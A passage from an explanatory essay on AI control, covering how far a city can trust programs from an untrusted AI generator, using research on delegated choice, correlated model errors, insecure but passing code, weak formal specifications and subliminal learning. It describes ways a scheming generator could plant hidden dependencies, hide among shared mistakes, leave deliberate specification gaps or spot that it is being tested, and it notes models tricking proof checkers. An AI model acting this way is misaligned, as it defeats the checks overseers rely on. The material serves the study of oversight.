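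The general proof uses a higher minimum, the median value of the best sample, so that the agent finds something eligible half the time (with a small adjustment for ties). The principal therefore gets at least the minimum at least half the time. For any one sample, the chance that none of the others is eligible is at least half. If that sample qualifies when no other does, the agent has no other choice, and the principal gets its full value. On average, she therefore gets at least half of the minimum plus at least half of the average amount by which the best sample exceeds it, which together come to at least half of the best sample's average value.

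Mathematicians use the same argument for prophet inequalities, which compare a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the best. In 1984, Ester Samuel-Cahn showed that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold gets at least half as much as the prophet on average. To connect the gambler's problem to their own, Kleinberg and Kleinberg arrange the agent's samples in its order of preference, with its favourite first. The agent proposes the first eligible sample, just as the gambler takes the first prize above the threshold.

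The guarantee improves if the agent's interests are unrelated to the principal's rather than opposed to them. If a proposal's value to the agent and its value to the principal are independent and vary continuously, a threshold secures about 63% of the best sample's value. If the principal can also see how much the agent gains from a proposal, she can set a higher threshold for proposals that benefit the agent more. This gets her close to 74.5% when the number of samples is large.

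Asking for a long list of proposals doesn't help in this model. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the agent can achieve anything it could under a more complicated procedure by making a single proposal, which the principal accepts or rejects. If she asks for 100 programs and picks one by a fixed rule, the agent can pad the list with programs it knows will lose. The result would change if she could check that the agent had drawn every program on the list, as a trusted party does when it counts the draws.

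Later work extends the model to agents that propose a set of items rather than a single one. In *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) gave fixed rules that secure a constant fraction of the best value for many such problems. They found that random rules do better in some cases but not in the worst case. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, Banihashem and colleagues showed that the connection with prophet inequalities is exact only if the allowed sets form a matroid, a structure in which any smaller allowed set can grow by taking an item from a larger one. Under looser constraints, where any part of an allowed set is also allowed, the principal can still secure a constant fraction even though the gambler can't.

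### Several agents

The basic guarantee already covers a group of searchers. Kleinberg and Kleinberg note that the samples can come from different distributions, for example when each employee in a team finds one solution. The principal still gets half of the best sample's value even if the whole team cooperates against her.

More agents also mean more draws. If the city hires a second agent with ten draws of its own and takes the better of the two proposals, its worst case is the same as with one agent that has twenty draws. The city can then raise the minimum from 79 to 86, and its average result rises from 71 to about 82. This holds even if the agents collude, because any eligible proposal is worth at least the minimum.

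If the agents don't collude, competition can improve the proposals further. An agent that gains only when the city picks its own program has a reason to offer more than the minimum, just as open access to the ballot brings the budget down to 50. But this works only for features the city can see and compare. If both agents benefit from the same hidden dependence, they can compete on savings while both including that dependence in their programs.

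### When the agent can design its options

All these guarantees depend on the agent drawing its samples from a distribution it did not make. If it can instead write programs to order and the minimum is 79, it will write one that saves exactly 79 and otherwise serves its own ends. The city still gets its 79, and may get it more often, since the agent no longer depends on luck. But it gets nothing above the minimum, even if the agent could have written a much better program. The comparison with the best of ten samples also no longer applies, because the agent isn't limited to ten samples.

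The more serious loss is of protection against harm that the minimum doesn't measure. Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the principal can see exactly how much a proposed solution is worth to her, but the city sees only the savings and the verifier's results. If harmful programs are rare, as with the generator that filters honest draws, a limit of ten draws still protects the city from harms that nobody thought to check for, but an agent that writes its own program can make it harmful every time.

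Voters in the setter model face a simpler problem. They can see the budget, and their veto keeps it to 80 when the setter wants 100, but the veto gives them no such power over anything that isn't on the ballot.

The effect of a bad fallback should carry over to AI generators, because it comes from the rules rather than from human psychology. The evidence from Oregon probably understates how well a generator could exploit those rules. The superintendents had to guess how people would vote, and 42 of 111 districts lost the first vote, whereas a generator with a copy of the verifier can test every program before submitting it. However, unlike voters whose schools are about to close, a verifier with fixed rules doesn't become more lenient when the fallback is bad, unless the people who run it change the rules.

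It is less clear that untrusted generators would show the restraint of some human setters. Officials in New York's small districts could have tried to push budgets up, but their proposals stayed closer to what the median voter wanted. They may have cared what their neighbours thought of them or agreed with them about the schools. An untrusted generator may have no such reason to hold back.

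## Experiments on how independent different AI models are

A city that buys pump programs from three companies gains little if all three programs share a flaw. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when some of them proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Such a low failure rate is very attractive for aircraft and railway signals, but it depends on the programs not failing together.

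### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

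Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those inputs, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

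Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a line, some students checked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. The students had independently found the same things difficult, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused any of the common faults they examined.

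*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains how programs can fail together more often than independence predicts, even when their programmers have no contact. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times as often. In general, the joint failure rate is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty between inputs.

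Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs from different development processes. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative if each process does well on the inputs where the other does badly. When it is negative, two programs, one from each process, would fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A designer who chooses generators from different companies hopes for this effect.

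### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had not followed the proper method. They said the problem was too small, the testing too light and the programming too casual. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which programmers wrote six versions in six languages. The 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

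Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether failures are independent. The UCLA team had published no test of independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics had also tested 20 programs from four universities and rejected independence. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the NASA result doesn't depend on their programmers or their methods.

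The voting results gave both sides some support. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. Voting greatly reduced failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one input in a million. Knight and Leveson claimed that calculations based on independence overstate the method's reliability, but they never claimed that the method was useless.

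Later work has not fully settled how much careful development can reduce correlated faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic. According to Almeida and colleagues, their experiment showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can greatly reduce joint failures.

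Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. For critical aircraft systems, that rate is about one failure in a billion hours, which a thousand copies running continuously would take more than a century to accumulate. The same problem applies to rare harms from AI generators. A designer who multiplies two measured risks of 1 in 10,000 gets a joint risk of 1 in 100 million, but would need hundreds of millions of tests to confirm it.

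### Coding agents and the same specification

AI systems make the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models in total, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

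Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains the three points. Programs from different companies' models made this mistake in all three languages.

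Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. About 68% of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The remaining groups failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419, although the worst single program had failed on more than 10,000. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the one that many programs shared.

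The launch program is a single task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. In about 66% of pairs, the programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, this happened in 72% of pairs.

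A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. No combination beat the best single model. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that some that failed in different ways had the same fault. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared one fault. The 12 models did not include the largest available at the time, so the exact figures may differ for newer systems.

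Almeida and colleagues instead counted a pair of programs as successful if either program was right. They used 14 models and three old contest problems for which they also had thousands of programs written by people before language models were common. Two AI programs generally failed together more often than independent programs would, but pairing an AI program with a human one usually worked better than pairing two AI programs or two human ones. On one problem, at a single-program failure rate of one in 100,000, pairs of human programs failed 212 times less often than single programs, AI pairs 119 times less often, and mixed pairs 407 times less often. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for.

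These ratios are unstable because the programs are very reliable and have few failures to count. One ratio reached 2.9 million, which Almeida and colleagues call an extreme anomaly. Still, the ratios are a reason for the city to keep its own engineers as one of the sources. The city would also need a way to tell which program in a pair was right if both passed the verifier.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

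Multiple-choice questions allow a more direct comparison, since researchers can see whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong answers. There, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

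More accurate models agreed more. The fitted statistical model predicts 74% agreement between two Helm models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each answer, likewise found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. This matters for oversight because both groups found that a model grading other models tends to favour those that resemble it. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking marks the wrong answer as correct.

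Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both findings could be true because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues considered only cases in which both models were wrong. For accurate models, these are the hardest or most misleading questions, and possibly some whose official answer is wrong. In the programming study, weaker models often failed on the same inputs because they made simple errors that stronger models avoided.

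Models also give similar answers to open-ended tasks, so the similarity isn't just a result of having few answers to choose from. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's answers did.

The agreement can extend across a whole market. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions, each with nine wrong answers, that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only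 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Correlated errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse, since several weak models can also outvote a strong one.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, in which models ranked applicants and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% would have got none. Fewer than six independent firms would have been enough to bring the share down to about 20%. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for every firm, so part of the agreement between firms may have been correct.

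### The effective number of samples

The same idea works for any group of correlated samples. Suppose *n* samples each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. For independent samples it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of samples:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 samples and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

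| Correlation (ρ) | 3 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Once there are several samples, lowering the correlation therefore helps much more than adding samples. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 samples to 100 barely increases the effective number of samples. Keeping 10 samples and lowering the correlation to 0.1 more than doubles it.

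The formula describes averages and can be badly misleading about the chance that everything fails at once. Suppose each of 100 critics misses a flaw 5% of the time. Half the time they all behave as one critic, and otherwise they judge independently, which makes the correlation 0.5. The chance that all 100 miss the flaw is then 2.5%. The formula gives an effective number of about two independent critics, who would both miss it only 0.25% of the time. Kim and colleagues' 60% can't be used as a correlation of 0.6 in the formula, because it is the rate of agreement among pairs that are already wrong.

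Polling models does not replace a verifier. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested polling on five benchmarks without convenient ways to check the answers. Even with 25 times the compute of a single answer, polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy and often reinforced shared misconceptions. When the models were uncertain, they were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the truth. In mathematics and code, extra samples are useful because a verifier can pick out a correct one. For the pump programs, more samples therefore help with water pressure, but voting protects much less against a dependence that nobody thought to check for.

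The same study gave different models random strings and asked them for pseudo-random outputs, and the outputs were also correlated. A designer who wants a random pick should therefore use a real source of randomness instead of asking the models to choose.

Even unanimous agreement among a system's answers can be weak evidence that they are correct. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) collected eight answers from one system to each of a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. When shown evidence against its own answer, the system abandoned wrong answers 14% to 27% of the time, depending on the question set, and right ones 3% to 6% of the time. Challenging an answer can thus provide information about its correctness that counting votes cannot,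 though most of the wrong answers survived the challenge.

### Which differences between models help

Nogueira and colleagues compared groups of three programs that shared a model, a programming language or a prompt style with groups that mixed these. They measured how much of the ideal gain from voting each group achieved. Kim and colleagues estimated how often two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer, depending on whether they share a company or a base architecture. Higher figures are better in the first three rows below, and lower figures are better in the last three.

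| What differs | Measure | Same | Different | With no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Share of ideal voting gain | 27% | 44% | 100% |
| Programming language | Share of ideal voting gain | 37% | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt style | Share of ideal voting gain | 41% | 44% | 100% |
| Company | Same wrong answer (Hugging Face) | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| Base architecture | Same wrong answer (Hugging Face) | 47% | 40% | 13% |
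| Company | Same wrong answer (Helm) | 62% | 60% | 33% |

Changing the model reduces correlation the most and changing the prompt barely reduces it, but most of the correlation remains after any one of these changes. Choosing particular models can work better than mixing them at random. The least correlated pair in the programming study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the ideal gain with three programs and 69% with five.

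The evidence on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, is less complete. Nogueira and colleagues kept it fixed. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a single model's output still lacked variety when they changed the temperature or the prompt. Almeida and colleagues cite another study in which higher temperatures produced a wider range of algorithms, but that study didn't measure whether the programs failed together less often.

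The effect of training data is harder to test because many companies keep their data secret. The differences between companies and architectures probably include some of this effect. A company's name can also fail to show what is inside its product. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A city that hired both companies might therefore overestimate how independent its two generators were.

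### Overlap and independence

Consensus sampling abstains less often when the models are similar, but similarity also makes it riskier to assume that enough of them are safe. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the method needs two safe ones. It will have too few safe models 2.8% of the time if each model's safety is independent of the others', and 10% of the time if the models are always safe or unsafe together.

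Agreement between correlated models is also weaker evidence. If two independent models each have a 10% chance of using the outside forecasting service, both use it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both use it 5.5% of the time. An engineer who takes their agreement to mean that the service is a sound choice would be wrong more than five times as often.

The results for code suggest that current models tend to write differently but make similar mistakes, which is the reverse of the ideal. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs by different models differed mostly on the surface, while their underlying structure and their failures were much more alike. A canonical form can remove many of the differences in wording, but it can't make the faults more varied.

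All these experiments measure mistakes that models make while trying to do a task, but an untrusted generator may fail on purpose. The correlation between two systems' mistakes on exam questions doesn't show whether they have different aims or are working together. A generator could also answer every test honestly and plant a dependence only in the programs that matter to it.

Such a generator can even use shared mistakes to avoid detection. If it can predict that most honest models will use the wrong circle, it can do the same, and neither a vote nor a comparison of probabilities will distinguish its program from theirs.

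## Experiments on what passes a check and still does harm

Limits on a generator's selection power protect people only if few admissible options are harmful. The harmful share of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier examples was an assumption. Researchers have measured a closely related quantity for computer code by giving AI systems programming tasks, keeping the programs that work, and counting how many of those an attacker could exploit.

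### Working programs that attackers can exploit

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 language models write backends, the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications, such as a calculator or a store of credit card numbers, with 14 programming frameworks. Each program was run through functional tests, which check whether it does its job, and then through attacks designed by security experts. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the functional tests, with working programs for 60% of tasks, but no model wrote programs that both worked and withstood the attacks for more than 35%. The attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The true share of exploitable programs may be higher, because the attacks cover only flaws the experts thought of.

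An easy way to write the calculator is to run the user's input as code. This gives correct answers but also lets a stranger run any code on the server. Secure calculators were about 15% longer than exploitable ones, and secure programs in general were about 6% longer. A selector that preferred short programs would therefore tend to pick insecure ones.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 186 tasks from large open-source projects. Each task was based on a security flaw that programmers had already repaired. The researchers went back to the version before the repair, deleted the flawed feature and asked an AI agent to write it again. They then ran separate tests for function and security. The agent that most often wrote working code, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced a working program in 57.0% of tasks and a program that was both working and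 secure in 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working programs were insecure. Across all 12 combinations of model and agent software, the insecure share of working programs ranged from 59% to 86%.

One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. The agent's version replied immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a fake check for such accounts so that every reply takes about the same time.

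Every task involves a feature that a human programmer once got wrong, so 79% probably overstates the share for ordinary programming. Even when Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, 73% of its working programs were insecure. More capable models weren't reliably safer. With the same agent software, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about twice as many working programs as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 65% of each model's working programs were insecure.

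### How many bits an insecure program takes

If 79.3% of the programs that pass a check are insecure, a generator needs only log₂(1/0.793), or about 0.33 bits, of selection power to guarantee an insecure program. It would need 13.3 bits if only 1 in 10,000 were insecure. At 79.3%, removing all of the generator's influence would reduce the risk only from 100% to 79%.

A formal safety specification should do much better than functional tests, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws for every input, while functional tests try a limited number of inputs and don't look for security flaws. But to reduce the share of accepted programs that are insecure from 79% to 1 in 10,000, the specification would have to reject all but about one in 38,000 of the insecure programs while accepting every secure one.

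The number of bits needed also depends on which flaws serve the generator's aims. A flaw that reveals usernames may be useless to it. If only one working program in a thousand had a useful flaw, the generator would need about ten bits.

### Proofs of weak specifications

AI systems can also write programs together with machine-checked proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested language models on those that passed quality checks. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and on 27% in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. In a random sample of AI-translated specifications, the researchers found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others came from human-written specifications that were already incomplete.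 The researchers also had to scan the submitted code for tricks that bypass the proof checker, including some they first saw models use during the experiments.

The gaps are much larger when an AI also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method on 164 small programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, a clause that says what must be true of the result. Dafny checked properties such as whether these programs would finish running, but not whether they did the task. The model was following its instructions, because the worked example in the prompt also had no postcondition, only a list of expected results, which Dafny assumes without proving.

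Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, which an AI also writes. Even so, 11.5% of verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Errors in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny could explain some of these failures, but a weak specification can also cause them. In one example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 has a valid proof. If all these failures counted as harm, a generator would need about three bits to guarantee a harmful program.

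Other studies of AI-written specifications have found the same weakness:

- *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case. The specification requires lowercase letters to become some capital letter, not necessarily the right one, and allows any result for other characters. A verifier for Java accepted it, and also accepted an empty specification.
- *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a model writing Dafny. In 60 of them the specification was too weak, while only four had trivial specifications.
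- *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) asked models to add checks to correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored only 0.26 out of 1 on whether its checks caught faulty versions. An example of a weak check is that a list's length is at least zero.

A generator that writes its own specification can deliberately leave a gap in it instead of having to search for one. The gap would be hard to recognise as deliberate, since models also leave similar ones by accident. Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing specifications directly, for example by turning the postcondition into a program that must accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. This finds a gap only if someone supplies a wrong answer that the gap lets through.

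### Preferences that pass through a filter

A check on individual items can also miss influence that is spread across a whole collection. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

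1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without mentioning the animal.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

One Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and up to 50.4% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher model that had been told to love wolves. But the figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen during training.

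Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference, to rule out a general effect of training on numbers. The preference still passed to the students. It is less clear which feature of the numbers carries it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency of each number and drew the lists at random, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, a family of small open models, and 5% to 36% remained in OLMo, another open family.

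Ordinary text can carry preferences too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases that had passed a strict filter for faithfulness. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction. They found that the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights, and also when the correction was very simple. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and found the strongest effect with the simplest correction.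 After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, students named cats 87% of the time with that correction and 3% of the time when training changed all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three models when all the weights changed, but Tang and colleagues found one in Pythia. A hostile teacher couldn't count on the effect, since it depends on settings that the student's trainer chooses, but many developers use LoRA for ordinary reasons.

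In one variant, the training examples come from an existing dataset instead of being written by the teacher. Feng and colleagues tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the method measures how much more the teacher favours the preferred answer when told to have a certain bias than when not told. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias. This resembles a generator that can only filter honest draws.

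The verifier in the pump example likewise checks programs one at a time. If the city trained its own AI on thousands of verified programs from an untrusted generator, that AI might acquire preferences that no one could detect by inspecting any single program. The experiments make this plausible, but most used simple preferences about animals.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect for a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is along *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which is never negative. So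 the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, and if the teacher's outputs changed, the step goes partly in the same direction as Δ. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only the first step near the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one per digit, and had three spare outputs that its training ignored. A student with the same starting weights learned to match only those spare outputs, on images of random noise, and could then recognise digits with 55.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

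At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student was moving in with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, but on average they aligned very slightly. Removing this shared component reduced accuracy to 10.1%, while the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. This fix requires knowing which ability or trait to remove, and people who suspect a hidden trait usually don't know what it is.

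Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with a shared base. Tang and colleagues also found it between models with different bases, but it was weaker. They counted a run as a transfer if the student's preference exceeded that of every control. This would rarely happen in more than 5% of runs by chance.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
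| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The city could therefore weaken this influence by building its own AI from a different base model than the generator's. That wouldn't always be enough, because the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

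### Training on what several teachers agree on

A student can also learn from several sources and keep only what they share. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume a developer buys training data for one task from several suppliers, some of whom may be hostile. The developer trains a separate teacher on each supplier's data, starting each from the same base model. The teachers jointly write new answers to all the training questions, and a fresh student learns from them.

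The teachers write each answer one word or part of a word at a time. The minimum rule gives each possible next word the lowest probability any teacher gives it, then rescales the results to add up to one. The base-relative rule compares each teacher's probability for a word with the base model's. If all the teachers moved the probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise, it keeps the base model's probability. It then rescales the results. Averaging the teachers would weaken a trait that only one of them had, but would not remove it.

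| Test | Useful behaviour in the student | Unwanted behaviour in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Two teachers that share a habit of ending with a joke but open with different labels | Joke in 94.1% of answers | No labels in 320 answers |
| Two teachers that share the joke habit but have hidden preferences for pandas or eagles | Joke in 86.2% of answers | Animal preferences 0.55 points above the base model |
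| Four teachers that identify what users want, of which one to three also learned unsafe medical advice | 86.4–87.5% accuracy | Unsafe advice in 2.5–5.0% of medical answers |

The first student used the minimum rule, and the others used the base-relative rule. The base model's accuracy in the medical test was 65.8%, so the students had learned the useful skill.

Narang and colleagues also tried consensus sampling, which compares whole answers, and set it to assume that only one model was safe. It abstained on every request in the test with labels because the teachers' full answers had too little in common. In the animal test it rarely abstained, but it kept more of the preferences than the base-relative rule did. A system that checks agreement word by word can drop a disputed word without rejecting the whole answer.

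The rescaling in the minimum rule can let a hostile supplier make a word very likely even when honest teachers give it a low probability. Suppose the next word decides which forecasting service a pump program uses. An honest teacher gives the outside service a probability of 1%, and a hostile supplier has trained its teacher to give it 99.99%. The minimum for the outside service is 1%, while the minimums for all other words add up to at most 0.01%. After rescaling, the outside service has a probability of about 99%. Adding more honest teachers doesn't help if each of them also gives it 1%. Consensus sampling doesn't rescale, so with the same two teachers and ten attempts it would abstain about 90% of the time.

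The base-relative rule resists this attack better, because a single teacher can't raise a word's score. If the honest teacher gives the same probabilities as the base model, the outside service stays at 1%. Another defence is a quorum, which Narang and colleagues introduced to handle useful behaviour that some suppliers don't teach. With four teachers and a quorum of three, each word gets its third-highest probability, so one hostile teacher can't push the other words down to almost zero.

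In a test where only three of four teachers had learned the joke habit, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, and the quorum produced 104. But a quorum also accepts harm that enough teachers share. In the medical test, one of 80 answers was unsafe when one teacher had unsafe training, 13 were unsafe when two did, and 36 when three did.

The method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. One company posing as several suppliers could break this assumption. Narang and colleagues built the datasets themselves, so the results don't show that independently collected data would differ enough for the method to work. They also didn't test suppliers that know the rule and design their data to defeat it.

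### Shaping a pool on purpose

None of these experiments tested whether a generator with aims of its own would deliberately shape a pool of verified options. The coding agents left flaws while trying to do their tasks. The teachers in the number experiments had instructions to love an animal but none to influence a student.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a hidden goal, such as making the city depend on a particular forecasting service, and asking it for 100 programs that pass a formal verifier. They could then compare how often the dependence appears in these programs and in programs from models without the goal. The ratio of the two rates would measure the model's selection power.

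That comparison requires many honest programs. Researchers would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no cases of the dependence to show with 95% confidence that it appears in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Even then, a low ratio would prove little if the generator had detected that it was being tested.

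## Cases from cryptography, compilers and AI search

Human designers of cryptography have already acted as untrusted generators. Everyone who encrypts data relies on algorithms and constants that someone else proposed, which experts test against known attacks before adoption. Cryptographers have therefore studied what a proposer can hide in an option that passes every public check, and they know of at least one probable example.

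### A random number standard with a spare key

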